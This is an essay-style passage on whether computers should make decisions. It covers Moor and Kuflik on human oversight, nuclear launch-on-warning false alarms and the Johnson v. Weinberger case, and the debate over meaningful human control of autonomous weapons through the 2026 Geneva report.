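Moor wanted people to judge computer decisions instrumentally, by asking in each situation whether a computer would serve their goals and values better than a person would. This led him to one permanent limit, that computers should never decide what our basic goals and values are or which come first. These include human life and happiness, less suffering, and the search for truth. He argued that no higher standard exists for checking a computer's choice of basic values, and that a computer that changed them might put its own kind's welfare above ours. He thought the limit would rule out very little, because people seldom change their basic values.

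In *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, the computer ethicist Deborah Johnson (2025) doubts that anyone can keep to the limit. She argues that values are intertwined with computer decision-making, so we cannot reserve them for people. Moor's example of a computer-driven car shows how this might happen. Its program needs settings for how long to wait behind a cyclist, and how hard to brake for a dog when a lorry is close behind. Each setting reflects a priority between safety and speed, or between one road user's safety and another's.

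The car's designers could choose these settings themselves, as Moor would presumably want. But Samuel's program adjusted its own weights, which was harmless in checkers because the only aim was to win. If a program for custody disputes learned how much weight to give a steady home against a close bond, it would be ranking values each time it decided a case. Moor could extend his limit to such programs, but then it would rule out many of the decisions Weizenbaum wanted to forbid. If he applied it only to very general aims like happiness and truth, computers could still settle most of the hard questions.

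### Who keeps watch

Moor thought that if computers dehumanised society, it would be because people had stopped taking responsibility for them. A computer causes its decisions, but it is not a person and nobody can sue it. People therefore have a continuing responsibility to ask what the computer is competent at, how that competence has been demonstrated, and why using a computer is better than using a person in the case at hand. He expected economic incentives, among other pressures, to discourage them from asking.

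Buchanan thought that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and remains able and willing to override it. Programmers can help by writing programs that show their line of reasoning and answer questions about their assumptions, as MYCIN did. Lederberg thought that the hardest problems might need programs that grow beyond anything their programmers wrote in detail, and that we might solve problems with them without understanding the solutions. He thought that we should treat such a program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". A hospital that applied Buchanan's standard would have to reject a program whose reasoning its doctors couldn't follow. Under Lederberg's standard, or Moor's, the hospital could use the program if its record was good enough.

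It is hard to establish that record for software. Arthur Kuflik's *Computers in control* (1999), reprinted directly after Moor's paper in Weckert's anthology *Computer Ethics* (2007), quotes engineers who analysed a module of only 100 lines and found 38 million possible paths through it, 500,000 of which valid input could reach. Testers cannot try them all, and a small mistake on an untested path can have enormous effects. Kuflik also described the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine whose faulty software gave a patient in Texas a fatal overdose. When the man cried out, a technician denied that the machine could have burned him. Kuflik thought the staff should have been ready to believe the patient and shut the machine down, not that they should give radiation by hand.

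Kuflik accepted that computers might become more reliable than people on the whole, but denied that they should therefore have the last word in every situation. If a computer flies a passenger jet better than pilots do, a bored pilot who thinks he could save 5% on fuel should leave it alone. But if the plane is heading into the side of a 12,000-foot mountain near Los Angeles, it would be foolish to do nothing just because the computer has a better record. Kuflik therefore proposed an override for emergencies that people can reliably recognise, perhaps one that works only when two crew members agree. Moor's imagined accident figures compared a car whose driver can always interfere with one whose driver never can, so they aren't evidence against letting a driver take over only when the car is plainly about to hit a wall.

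Even an emergency override may sometimes be a bad idea, but people must keep the power to review the computer periodically, which Kuflik called background oversight, and to withdraw its authority if necessary. He compared this to trusting a doctor. A sensible patient follows a good doctor's advice without checking every prescription, but leaves if the doctor turns up drunk. It is rational to hand over authority on those terms, but handing it over with no means of taking it back is abdication, which Kuflik thought no responsible person could commit.

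The reason is that "responsible" can mean different things. A computer can be responsible for a plane's course in the sense that the heart is responsible for pumping blood, but that doesn't make it able to explain itself, weigh objections it had not considered, or apologise and make amends. Kuflik did not rule out that some future machine could do all this, and thought that excluding one because of what it was made of would be akin to racism. Until then, the people who put the computer in charge have to answer for what it does.

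Kuflik suspected that he and Moor did not really disagree, and in practice they seem not to. The passenger in Moor's car cannot grab the wheel, but a government could still take all such cars off the road. But their reasons differ. Kuflik derived the duty of oversight from what it is to be a morally autonomous person, so the duty would hold however good the machines became. Moor judged arrangements by their results, so if a computer became better than any human committee at reviewing other computers, he would have a reason to hand over the reviewing too. Moor could object that the computer is not a person and cannot answer for anything, but then he would be saying that who answers for a decision matters apart from its results.

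### What evidence can settle

Moor was right to ask for evidence about Weizenbaum's predictions. Weizenbaum's claim that computers will never understand a defendant well enough is a prediction, although he presented it as a necessity, and so is his fear of dependence on computers. Moor's method could account for dependence, since he wanted to know the consequences of using a computer as well as its competence. But if the dependence is irreversible, the evidence for it may arrive too late for anyone to act on it.

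Evidence can't settle whether the basis of a decision matters apart from its result. Kuflik gave an example in which it does. A program works out what your mother would like for her birthday, orders it and pays, while you spend a few seconds typing the request. She may get a better present than you would have chosen, but giving it loses much of its point because the present no longer shows that you thought about her. If that is right, competence isn't always the only test. But most defendants would care more about a correct verdict than a thoughtful one, so Weizenbaum would need to explain why the person on trial is owed the judge's own thought.

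Weizenbaum's worry about responsibility holds up best against these critics' objections. None of them thought that a computer could be responsible for a decision, and Moor expected people to blame computers for their own decisions. He imagined a company spokesman announcing that a computer had decided on a 20% layoff. An employee who asked what the computer was competent to decide would learn that it had only listed the fifth of the staff with the least seniority, and that somebody in the company had chosen the 20%.

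## Nuclear launch and how the objection reached weapons campaigns

Buchanan's competent manager needs time to question a program before overriding it. If satellites and radar show incoming nuclear missiles, a president may have only minutes. In the 1980s a group of American computer scientists argued that this was too little time, and one computer manager took the argument to court. At least one member of the group later joined the campaign against autonomous weapons, so the nuclear dispute is the most promising place to look for a link between Weizenbaum's book and the demand for meaningful human control.

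### Launch on warning

Under a policy of launch on warning, a country fires its own missiles when its sensors indicate that enemy missiles are coming, before any of them has exploded. The alternative is to ride out the attack and retaliate once it has certainly happened. In *Computer System Reliability and Nuclear War*, Borning (1987) described how little time launch on warning allows. A missile from the Soviet Union took about half an hour to reach the United States, and American radar could first detect it about halfway through its flight. Satellites could spot a burning engine within seconds, but computers needed minutes to process the data. Submarines could fire from much closer, and the US Pershing II missiles stationed in Western Europe would have given Soviet leaders 12 minutes or less.

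Strategists considered the policy because missiles had become more accurate. Half of the old Titan II's warheads would have landed within 1,300 metres of the target, compared with 280 metres for the Minuteman III. At that accuracy even a hardened silo was at risk, and a government that expected to lose its missiles on the ground might prefer to launch them before they were hit.

As decision time shrinks, computers take over more of the decision without anyone formally handing it to them. They have to combine readings from many sensors, and people have less time to check the result. The physicist Richard Garwin went further in a 1979 proposal, meant only for use if American submarines became vulnerable. Planners would settle the procedure in advance, and the national leadership would judge only whether a massive attack was under way. If it was, about 50 missiles would launch unarmed, and a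 coded command could arm them in flight. By Weizenbaum's standard, leaders who match a satellite reading to a plan have decided without choosing. Garwin could have replied that people made the choice when they wrote the plan, with far more time to think than they would have during an attack.

According to Science for the People's *Launch On Warning*, the system the Pentagon was considering would leave the decision to launch entirely to machines. This overstates the automation in Garwin's version, in which people would have confirmed the attack, though they would have relied almost wholly on what the computers showed them.

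Garwin calculated that even with a thousand false signals a minute, the risk of one imitating the launch code would shorten the average human life by less than a tenth of a second. Borning accepted the arithmetic but thought it misleading because it left out other things that could go wrong. The proposal relied on one kind of sensor, while existing procedures required confirmation from two. Soviet officers would also have seen 50 missiles coming and could not have known they were unarmed.

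### A test tape, a chip and the Moon

On 9 November 1979, a NORAD computer ran a test tape of a simulated attack while connected, through human error, to the live warning system for attacks on North America. Ten fighter aircraft took off during the six-minute alert.

At 1:26 a.m. on 3 June 1980, screens at the Strategic Air Command in Nebraska showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States, and 18 seconds later they showed more. Staff there telephoned NORAD, which had no sign of a launch. The screens cleared, then showed missiles coming from Soviet territory, while the Pentagon's screens showed missiles from submarines. About a hundred bomber crews started their engines on orders from the duty controller, and a command aircraft took off in Hawaii. The senior duty officers at the three command posts conferred and noticed that the displays followed no logical pattern and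 disagreed with one another. The alert ended after three minutes and 12 seconds. The fault recurred three days later.

Engineers traced the false warning to a single chip. To test its communication lines, NORAD constantly sent messages in the same form as a real warning, with a zero for the number of missiles. When the chip failed, random digits replaced the zero. According to a Pentagon document quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Could a Failed Computer Chip Lead to Nuclear War?*, the chip cost 46 cents and "simply wore out".

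Borning thought that the United States had come nowhere near launching its missiles in either case, mainly because the procedure included human judgement and people had time to use it. This is good evidence for keeping a person in the loop, but the officers had a second source of information that disagreed with the first, and the world was fairly calm. Another crew might lack these advantages. Borning expected officers to be slower to blame the computer during a war or a severe crisis. He also worried that each side would see the other's precautions and raise its own alert in response.

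Better engineering could have prevented the June alarms, since the messages lacked even standard error checks. It would not have prevented an alarm on 5 October 1960, when a radar in Greenland picked up the rising Moon and the warning system indicated a massive Soviet attack with 99.9% certainty. Nobody had thought of the Moon when specifying the system. Borning pointed out that mathematically proving a program correct shows only that it matches its specification, so a proof would not have caught the omission.

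Long use under real conditions would correct that kind of mistake and build the record that Moor and Lederberg asked for. But a nuclear warning system has to work during a crisis between nuclear powers, and nobody can run a hundred such crises to test it. Borning's objection to relying on such a system is contingent, because proof that it works would answer the objection, but nobody can safely collect that proof. He thought nuclear command could not do without computers, and he did not ask for a ban on them. He wanted leaders never to have to choose between launching quickly and losing the ability to launch, and he discussed a proposal by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, to withhold authority for any retaliation for 24 hours after an attack.

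### Johnson v. Weinberger

Clifford Johnson, a computer manager at Stanford University, sued the Secretary of Defense, Caspar Weinberger, to have launch on warning declared unconstitutional in peacetime. A federal district court dismissed the case in July 1984, and Johnson appealed. In *Johnson vs. Weinberger* (1985), a transcript of the Ninth Circuit appeal hearing that Johnson later posted online, three judges try to work out exactly what he objected to.

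His lawyer, Claudia Brisson, argued that only Congress can declare war, and that a launch triggered by a warning, perhaps a false one, would start a nuclear war before Congress could act. She also argued that the Constitution makes the president commander in chief, and that launch on warning violated this "by delegating his power to a computer". A judge asked whether Congress could resolve these objections by approving the policy. Brisson thought approval would resolve the first but not the second, because the president would still have lost his ability to exercise discretion.

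The second claim comes close to Weizenbaum's rule. It would have held even if the computer were perfectly reliable, since the president would still not be deciding. But it rested on the Constitution giving the decision to one particular person, rather than on anything special about machines, so a president who let a general decide would have broken the same rule. Johnson later sued again, claiming, according to Borning, that launch on warning unlawfully delegated presidential powers to subordinates because the president would have no time to decide.

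Johnson's case was also narrower than a call to ban automatic weapons. Brisson told the judges that he objected to retaliatory missiles but not to automatic interceptors, including those in the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's proposed missile shield, which critics called Star Wars.

One judge stated the theory more clearly than Brisson had, suggesting that if a computer would decide whether to strike, then installing the system was itself a decision to go to war under certain conditions. John Penrose, for the government, was not sure that this was the plaintiff's theory, and answered that Congress had approved the system, if one existed, by funding it. The judge replied that appropriating money does not count as approval.

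Penrose mainly argued that the court should not rule at all. The question, he said, was whether launch on warning belonged before judges, not whether it was "the dumbest idea since the Dred Scott decision", the 1857 ruling that denied citizenship to Black Americans. Under the political question doctrine, which the Supreme Court set out in *Baker v. Carr* (1962), courts stay out of matters that the Constitution assigns to another branch or that judges have no workable standard for deciding. Penrose thought nuclear strategy met both conditions. He also defended the capability itself, arguing that a submarine off the coast might hit Washington within three minutes and that an enemy would be less likely to try if it knew the United States could still respond. One of the judges found this argument persuasive.

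The district court had accepted the political question argument, but the appeals court upheld the dismissal for a different reason. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The State* (1985), the court found no evidence that the government had officially adopted launch on warning. Brisson had struggled with this point at the hearing. She gave conflicting answers when asked whether the capability existed or was only under development, and conceded that the complaint might need amending.

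The evidence would have been hard to get. An Air Force general had told the Senate that launch on warning was a useful option because the enemy could not be certain whether the United States would use it, so the military had good reason never to confirm or deny the policy. About eleven weeks after the hearing, Blair told a House subcommittee that official doctrine was a poor guide to practice and that the United States was "operationally geared for launch on warning". The same appeals court decided the second suit on 27 June 1988, according to Justia's *1988 Ninth Circuit US Court of Appeals Case Law*. No court declared launch on warning unconstitutional, and the judges who heard Johnson's first appeal did not decide whether a president may delegate the launch decision to a computer.

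### From computer professionals to killer robots

Computer Professionals for Social Responsibility (CPSR) backed Johnson. The engineer Severo Ornstein, who had helped build the ARPANET, a forerunner of the internet, started the group with Laura Gould in 1981 as an electronic mailing list at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto. It became a formal organisation in 1983. Borning's article also grew out of his work with CPSR, according to its online edition. In the 1987 version he thanked Johnson, Ornstein and David Parnas, a software engineer who had resigned from a Star Wars advisory panel because he thought that nobody could ever trust its software.

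CPSR also took up weapons that would act without a crew. In 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, announced the Strategic Computing Initiative, a five-year, $600 million programme. One of its goals was a robot vehicle that could travel long distances on its own for reconnaissance and attack. Ornstein, Brian Smith and Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the Xerox centre, published a critical assessment for CPSR in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1984, and DARPA's director replied. The present campaign can therefore be traced through this group to an actual proposal for an autonomous weapon, made almost thirty years earlier.

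Weizenbaum had close, well-documented ties to this professional movement. In 1988 CPSR gave him its Norbert Wiener Award, named after the mathematician whose warning he had quoted in 1972. He was also active in CPSR's German counterpart, the Forum of Computer Scientists for Peace and Social Responsibility (FIfF, from its German initials), founded in 1984 as Pershing II missiles were arriving in West Germany. Biographical accounts usually list him among its founders.

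Weizenbaum's argument is harder to find there. Borning's article has 142 references, none of them to Weizenbaum. Borning shared Weizenbaum's fear of large systems that nobody completely understands, but he based it on the experience of software engineers. He never claimed that a computer would decide on the wrong basis even when its decision was correct.

Suchman is the clearest personal link between the two periods. Her 1987 book *Plans and Situated Actions* discusses ELIZA, so she knew Weizenbaum's work, but she used it there to explain how people make sense of a machine's replies, not to say what computers ought to decide. She later moved to Lancaster University and joined the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, the physicist Jürgen Altmann and the philosophers Peter Asaro and Robert Sparrow had founded the committee in 2009, the year after Weizenbaum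 died. Its early aims included banning machines that decide to kill people and banning nuclear weapons on unmanned vehicles. Making much the same point as Borning had about the Moon, Suchman told the Geneva weapons talks in 2016 that a machine could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, because doing so depends on reading a situation that nobody can fully specify in advance.

### What the campaign's first texts cite

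Four early texts set out the argument against autonomous weapons. Asaro argued in a 2012 article in the *International Review of the Red Cross* that the decision to kill must remain with a person who can weigh the case, much as a trial needs a human judge. Human Rights Watch published *Losing Humanity* the same year. In 2013 Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called for a moratorium, and the British organisation Article 36 published its paper calling for meaningful human control.

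None of the four appears to cite Weizenbaum. Human Rights Watch and Heyns drew on recent work on military robots by Sharkey, Sparrow, Asaro and the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Arkin thought that machines might one day obey the laws of war better than soldiers do. Asaro's comparison with a trial closely resembles Weizenbaum's, but lawyers had their own reasons for making it, since people facing execution have long had a right to a hearing.

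Weizenbaum may have influenced the campaign without being cited, since an AI researcher of Sharkey's generation is likely to have known his book, and ideas often spread without credit to their author. But the documents support only a link through people, with Suchman carrying a concern about computers in war from CPSR to the robot arms control committee. The similarity between Weizenbaum's reasons and the campaign's is only a resemblance unless someone finds a text that connects them. The European legal right against automated decisions has a separate origin, in French law of the 1970s.

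### The 2024 statement on nuclear decisions

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and affirmed the need to keep human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already made this commitment in its 2022 nuclear policy review, and Britain and France had made similar statements. It was China's first such commitment alongside the United States.

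The statement is not a treaty. It does not define control or provide a way to check whether either side complies, and Biden left office two months after it was issued. As of late 2026, each government still decides how much force to give it.

The Lima wording also covers less than the American policy of 2022, which promised a human in the loop for every action critical to informing or carrying out the president's decision. It applies only to the decision to use the weapons, not to the computers that detect an attack, and it sets no minimum time for anyone to question their warnings. A president who believed the screens on 3 June 1980 and ordered a launch within three minutes would have complied with the Lima wording.

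## Human control over weapons: what the rule requires

In Lima, Biden and Xi promised human control without defining it. Governments and campaigners have been trying to define it for conventional weapons since 2012, and they differ most over what has to happen after launch. American officials are satisfied if a commander has thought carefully beforehand. Many campaigners also want a person to be able to follow the attack and stop it.

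### Judgment or control

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in November 2012 and revised it in January 2023. Both versions require designers to build these weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". In a paper for the Geneva talks in 2018, the US government explained that no single level of judgment suits every weapon and situation. According to the Congressional Research Service, human judgment means taking part in the decision about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require steering it by hand.

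The directive is much more exact about the weapon than about the person using it. Testers must show that the weapon works as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must complete its attacks within a period and an area that match the commander's intentions, and if it can't, it must break off or ask the operator. Senior officials have to approve an autonomous weapon before formal development starts and again before units receive it. Weapons that defend a crewed base or ship, under an operator's supervision, against attacks that come too fast or in too great a number are exempt from this review. So are "semi-autonomous" weapons, which attack only targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. The directive doesn't specify how much a colonel must know about a village before she sends a weapon over it. It only requires her to act with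 appropriate care and within the law of war.

The organisation Article 36 takes its name from the treaty article that obliges states to check whether new weapons are legal. In a 2013 paper, it called for meaningful human control over individual attacks and set conditions for that control. The people who plan an attack need adequate information about the target, its surroundings and the weapon's effects. A person has to start the attack by a positive act, and the people who assessed the information and carried out the attack have to answer for the result.

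Heather Roff, a political scientist, and Richard Moyes of Article 36 explained the word "meaningful" in a 2016 briefing paper. They began with two cases that they expected almost everyone to reject. In the first, a machine uses force with no human control. In the second, a person presses a fire button whenever a computer indicates that he should, without understanding the situation. The word "meaningful" excludes the second case, even though a human is technically in the loop.

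American officials preferred "judgment" because, as they argued in the 2018 paper, automatic functions can sometimes carry out a commander's intention more accurately than a person could. A person has less control over a missile that steers itself into a bunker than over a bomb released by hand, but the missile is more likely to hit. The argument is sound, but it only addresses accuracy. If the bunker turns out to be full of families, a commander whose judgment ended at launch can't stop the strike.

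Both adjectives leave open how much control is required. Gulf News' *Can humans stay in control as AI transforms modern warfare?* quotes a French admiral who describes his country's standard as "appropriate control" by a commander, which varies with the system and the situation. Article 36 itself told the Geneva talks in May 2025 that phrases like its own were an "overarching shorthand", according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It said states would have to give them substance through more specific rules about the weapon and the context of its use.

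### Knowledge, time and a way to stop

Roff and Moyes proposed four elements of meaningful control. The technology has to be predictable, reliable and transparent. The user needs accurate information about the outcome sought, how the technology works and the context in which it will operate. A person has to judge and act in time, and be able to intervene in time. Finally, the people who build and buy weapons, as well as those who use them, have to be accountable to a certain standard.

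Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, two American specialists in military technology, offered a shorter list in 2015. Scharre had led the working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, and Horowitz later oversaw its revision. In their view, operators must make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and must know enough about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully. The weapon must also be designed and tested, and the operators trained, so that they have effective control over its use.

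The lists overlap on information and testing, but Horowitz and Scharre did not require a power to intervene after launch. They wanted to judge autonomous weapons against the control that soldiers actually have in war. An artillery crew can't call back a shell, and nobody concludes that the crew has lost control of it. If the power to intervene were essential, many ordinary weapons would fail the rule.

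But a shell lands within a minute or two, on coordinates that somebody chose. The crew doesn't need a way to stop it because little will change while it is in the air. Much more can change while a weapon searches for hours, so the artillery comparison helps only for short attacks. Whether people need to be able to intervene therefore seems to depend on how long the weapon acts alone and how much its surroundings can change in that time, a point that neither list made explicit.

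A weapon's engineers may be able to predict that it will attack anything matching a certain pattern, while its user can't predict what will match that pattern on a given day. Article 36's *Target profiles* (2020) proposed building the rules around these patterns. A target profile is the set of sensor readings that triggers an attack, such as the heat and shape of a tank's engine. Someone who launches such a weapon authorises force against whatever fits the profile, which may include a tractor.

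### Limits on targets, area and duration

In 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommended that states ban autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot sufficiently understand, predict and explain, and ban the use of autonomous weapons against people. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which they are used, for instance by keeping them away from places where civilians are present. It also recommended that people supervise the weapons effectively and be able to intervene and deactivate them in time.

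ICRC (2026) repeated the request for a ban on targeting humans directly and asked states to restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to military objectives "by nature". A tank or a missile battery is military by nature, but a school is a military objective only while soldiers are using it as a barracks. In the September session of the Geneva talks, the ICRC's delegate explained that an object that is military by nature is much less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes, according to a machine-made transcript, *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (United Nations, 2026). A weapon programmed to attack the school while soldiers are there may strike after they have left and hit children.

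The ICRC has never specified a maximum area or duration for a weapon's operation. Its delegate defended this in September, saying that the measures in the draft set no such thresholds and reflected what armies already do. The delegate also told the meeting that the law requires people to control a weapon's effects in the circumstances of a specific attack, because existing rules already oblige users to anticipate, direct and limit those effects. It does not necessarily require direct control over the weapon itself. A time limit can therefore be a form of control, even if nobody intervenes after launch.

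The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric, gave a different reason in a speech in May 2025. She said in the ICRC's *Preserving human control over the use of force* that states had to make sure humans keep control of life-and-death decisions "whatever the context". Limits on area and duration guard against machines that hit the wrong target, so a better machine could safely be given a larger area. Spoljaric's reason would apply even to a machine that never hit the wrong target, but it fits awkwardly with the ICRC's own list, which permits a machine to choose which tank to destroy, even with the crew inside.

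*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) accepts the contingent reason but rejects the broader conclusion. It argues that distinction, the legal duty to tell civilians from combatants, limits how, when and where armies may use autonomous weapons but cannot justify a blanket ban on existing or near-future ones. The ICRC does not ask for a blanket ban, and it could accept this argument for everything except weapons aimed at people. To justify banning those weapons however well they distinguish soldiers from civilians, the ICRC needs a reason other than distinction.

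### Tracking and tracing

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, thought the debate lacked a theory of what control is. In their 2018 article *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, they took one from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argued that a person controls her actions well enough to be responsible for them only if she acts from a mechanism that is her own and responds to reasons. A driver who would brake if a child ran out has this kind of control even on an empty road. A compulsive thief lacks it if he would steal no matter what reasons he had not to.

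Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned this into two conditions for systems that combine people and machines. The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts in its surroundings. For a weapon, the relevant reasons include sparing civilians and not attacking people who have surrendered. A weapon meets this condition if its behavior would change when those reasons required it.

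The other condition, tracing, requires that somebody in the chain of design and use be in a position to understand what the system can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may justly blame her for those effects. Fischer and Ravizza used tracing for cases such as the drunk driver, who may have no control at the moment of the crash but is responsible because he chose to drink and drive. A commander can likewise be responsible for what a weapon does an hour after she launched it, provided she understood what she was launching.

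An operator who approves every target without understanding the display fails tracing, and the weapon he supervises may also fail tracking. Neither condition requires a human in the loop, so a machine that nobody is watching could satisfy both. Weizenbaum would probably have objected to this, because tracking tests whether the machine's behaviour varies with human reasons, and a machine could pass that test by a process quite unlike human understanding.

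Tracking is hard to apply because it depends on which reasons are "relevant". If a commander wants to empty a village, a weapon that kills its inhabitants one by one responds very well to his reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven avoid this result by requiring the weapon to respond to moral reasons, so someone has to settle which reasons those are before anyone can apply the test. The law of war supplies some of them. But it includes proportionality, the rule against attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. Nobody has written that rule as a formula to which a machine could respond.

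### A munition over a valley

Suppose an army major wants to clear a valley of air defences before helicopters fly through it. She launches a loitering munition, a small aircraft with a warhead that circles until it finds something to attack. She has no link to it after launch, but she has limited it to a zone of ten kilometres by ten and a flight of two hours. It searches for the radio emissions of one type of air-defence radar and dives on the first match. If it finds none in time, it destroys itself over an empty hillside. Israel's Harpy, which dates from the 1990s, works roughly like this.

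Under the Pentagon's directive, the munition is autonomous because the major chose a type of radar and let the machine select which one to attack. Senior officials would have had to approve the munition long before she received it. She exercises judgment by choosing the valley, the time and the type of target, which is probably enough to satisfy the directive. If a scout had found one radar on one ridge, and the munition could search only that ridge, it would count as semi-autonomous and need no senior review.

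Whether she meets Horowitz and Scharre's standard depends on what she knows. Suppose she has photographs from that morning, knows that nobody lives in the valley and has trained with the weapon. She then makes an informed decision with a tested weapon, and the lack of a link to the munition does not count against her. Roff and Moyes would also accept her information and the weapon's reliability, but they would object that she cannot intervene in time. If the two sides agree a ceasefire forty minutes after launch, she cannot stop the munition from attacking a target it finds.

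Her case fits the ICRC's limits fairly well. A military radar is a military objective by nature, the zone and the time are bounded, and no civilians are nearby. But in 2021 the ICRC also wanted effective supervision and the ability to deactivate the weapon. Its September 2026 statement that the law demands control over effects makes the missing link look less serious. Reasonable officers could read the ICRC's position either way.

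The tracking condition leads to a more unusual conclusion. The munition responds to radio emissions, while the major has several reasons that bear on the attack. She wants the route open, she wants to spare civilians, and she would not want to kill the radar's crew after a ceasefire. In the empty valley there are no civilians to spare, so the munition's inability to respond to that reason seems harmless. If there were a clinic in the valley, the munition would fail the tracking condition even if it struck a radar far from the clinic, because it would have dived just the same with ambulances parked beside the radar. Under Moor's test of competence, which relies mainly on results, the strike would be a success.

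Tracing can fail even when everyone has followed procedure. Suppose the manufacturer updated the munition's library of signals last month and included an older radar that a small civilian airfield in the zone still uses. The engineer who added the radar didn't know about the valley, and the major, who knew about the airfield, didn't know about the update. If nobody was in a position to put these facts together, an attack on the airfield would leave a responsibility gap, a harm for which no person can fairly be held responsible. The attack would also breach the requirement for accurate information in the other accounts, so the theories agree that something went wrong but differ over why it matters.

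Giving the major a link to the munitions does not ensure that she can judge each target. If thirty munitions are circling and she can cancel any attack within ten seconds of a warning tone, she can intervene but has too little time to learn anything about each radar. If the army instead has her approve every attack, the munitions no longer count as autonomous weapons under the directive, and the senior review is no longer required. She is then in the loop, but she may know less about each target than the major who launched one munition into an empty valley and was not in the loop.

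The time limit causes a less obvious disagreement. Suppose the munition could stay up for two weeks and search a whole province. The directive requires its attacks to match the period and area that the commander intended, and she intended two weeks and a province. Only the law of war and the directive's vague word "appropriate" would restrict her. Article 36 asked for control over individual attacks because a mission of that size contains many of them, and nobody could judge them all at once. Tracking and tracing set no time limit either, but the longer the munition flies, the more reasons arise that it can't respond to.

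If the major changes the target profile from radars to men carrying rifles, the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots both reject the attack outright. The directive has no such ban, although its exemption for defensive weapons does not cover attacks on people. The tracking condition would allow the attack in principle if the machine could recognise people who are surrendering or wounded, and farmers carrying hunting rifles. Campaigners who would still object are relying on the dignity of the person targeted.

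### The text of September 2026

States discuss these weapons in Geneva through a group of governmental experts. From 2024 the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, had it work on a "rolling text", which he revised after each round. The group's task was to agree on elements of an instrument without deciding whether the instrument would be binding. GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) described the human role as "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Any of the convention's 128 parties could block the result.

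The CCW Group of Governmental Experts adopted a report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, formally on 4 September 2026 but actually in the early hours of the 5th, after the chair had proposed stopping the clock. The report defines a lethal autonomous weapon system as a combination of weapons and other components that can identify, select and engage a target "in a way that results in loss of life" and "without intervention by a human being operating the system", as quoted by the law scholar Aurel Sari in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026).

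The chair put his reading of the definition on record a few hours before adoption, according to a United Nations transcript. On his reading, the definition depends on what a system can do, whatever its designers intended. The major's munition is therefore covered if its attack can kill, even though she wants only to destroy a radar. He also said that the definition covers a weapon that chooses its targets within a category. He distinguished this from attacking a specific group of targets that personnel have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. The distinction is very close to the Pentagon's line between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons.

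Sari thinks the definition leaves important questions open. Earlier drafts referred to "functionally integrated" components, which left out equipment that merely helps, like a weather station that sends data to a missile battery. The adopted wording requires only that components operate together. In a network, one drone may detect a target, software elsewhere may confirm it and a third machine may fire, with the roles changing from one attack to the next. Read literally, the new wording could make equipment part of an autonomous weapon because it can contribute to an attack. The chair, however, believed the new wording meant the same as the old.

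Delegates disagreed over the draft's change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Israel's delegate had objected, according to the United Nations transcript, that the old phrase encouraged people to read it as requiring continuous human control of the system. Britain's delegate thought people were only one part of the controls that an army needs. Under the new wording, a geographical boundary programmed into the munition could more easily count as control. In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Human Rights Watch had asked states to attach "human" to both nouns. Greece also preferred that, but accepted the change because the draft made clear that humans exercise the control.

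Ireland wanted users to be able to act on their judgment throughout the weapon's operation, which would have ruled out the major's munition unless it had a link. Singapore's delegate replied that an air-defence system may have only seconds to meet an incoming threat, too little time for a person to intervene meaningfully. Hawley's experience with Patriot supports the delegate's argument for ballistic missiles. The argument is much weaker for a munition that circles for two hours, and a rule could have treated the two kinds of weapon differently.

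Under the draft that Human Rights Watch praised on 1 September, control included a responsible chain of command; limits on the scale, time, space, types of target and number of engagements; an assurance that only a human can change the system's targets and mission parameters; and the ability to deactivate or neutralise it. Bangladesh complained that words like "can limit" made safeguards optional. Canada did not regard the measures as existing or cumulative obligations. The ICRC insisted that all the measures were required, though their details would vary.

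On 3 September the chair circulated a revised text with one paragraph removed. Some delegations would not accept the word "shall" in that paragraph because it suggested a treaty, and he feared that "should" would weaken existing obligations. Austria regretted the loss of provisions, including those on manufacturing. According to a United Nations transcript, Switzerland called the remaining text a minimum and warned against diluting it further.

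Delegates diluted it further the next night. According to Human Rights Watch, the final text does not mention ethical considerations, design and development, or predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. It also covers only international humanitarian law, the law of war, while the draft covered all applicable international law. The chair later described its scope as the international law that applies in armed conflict, which could be slightly wider than humanitarian law. Human Rights Watch names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on changes. The Straits Times' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*, a Reuters report, adds that the United States wanted flexibility on human judgment.

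The remaining text requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law and describes how people exercise them, according to the chair's summary in another transcript, United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. It also requires that people can understand the weapon's use and its anticipated effects in different circumstances, which restores part of what the cuts removed. In March, Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) had argued that understanding a weapon's effects depends on its being predictable and reliable. If that is right, an army whose munition behaves erratically still can't meet the requirement. But officers no longer have to explain why the munition selected one radar over another, and the text no longer mentions traceability, which would have helped an investigator find out.

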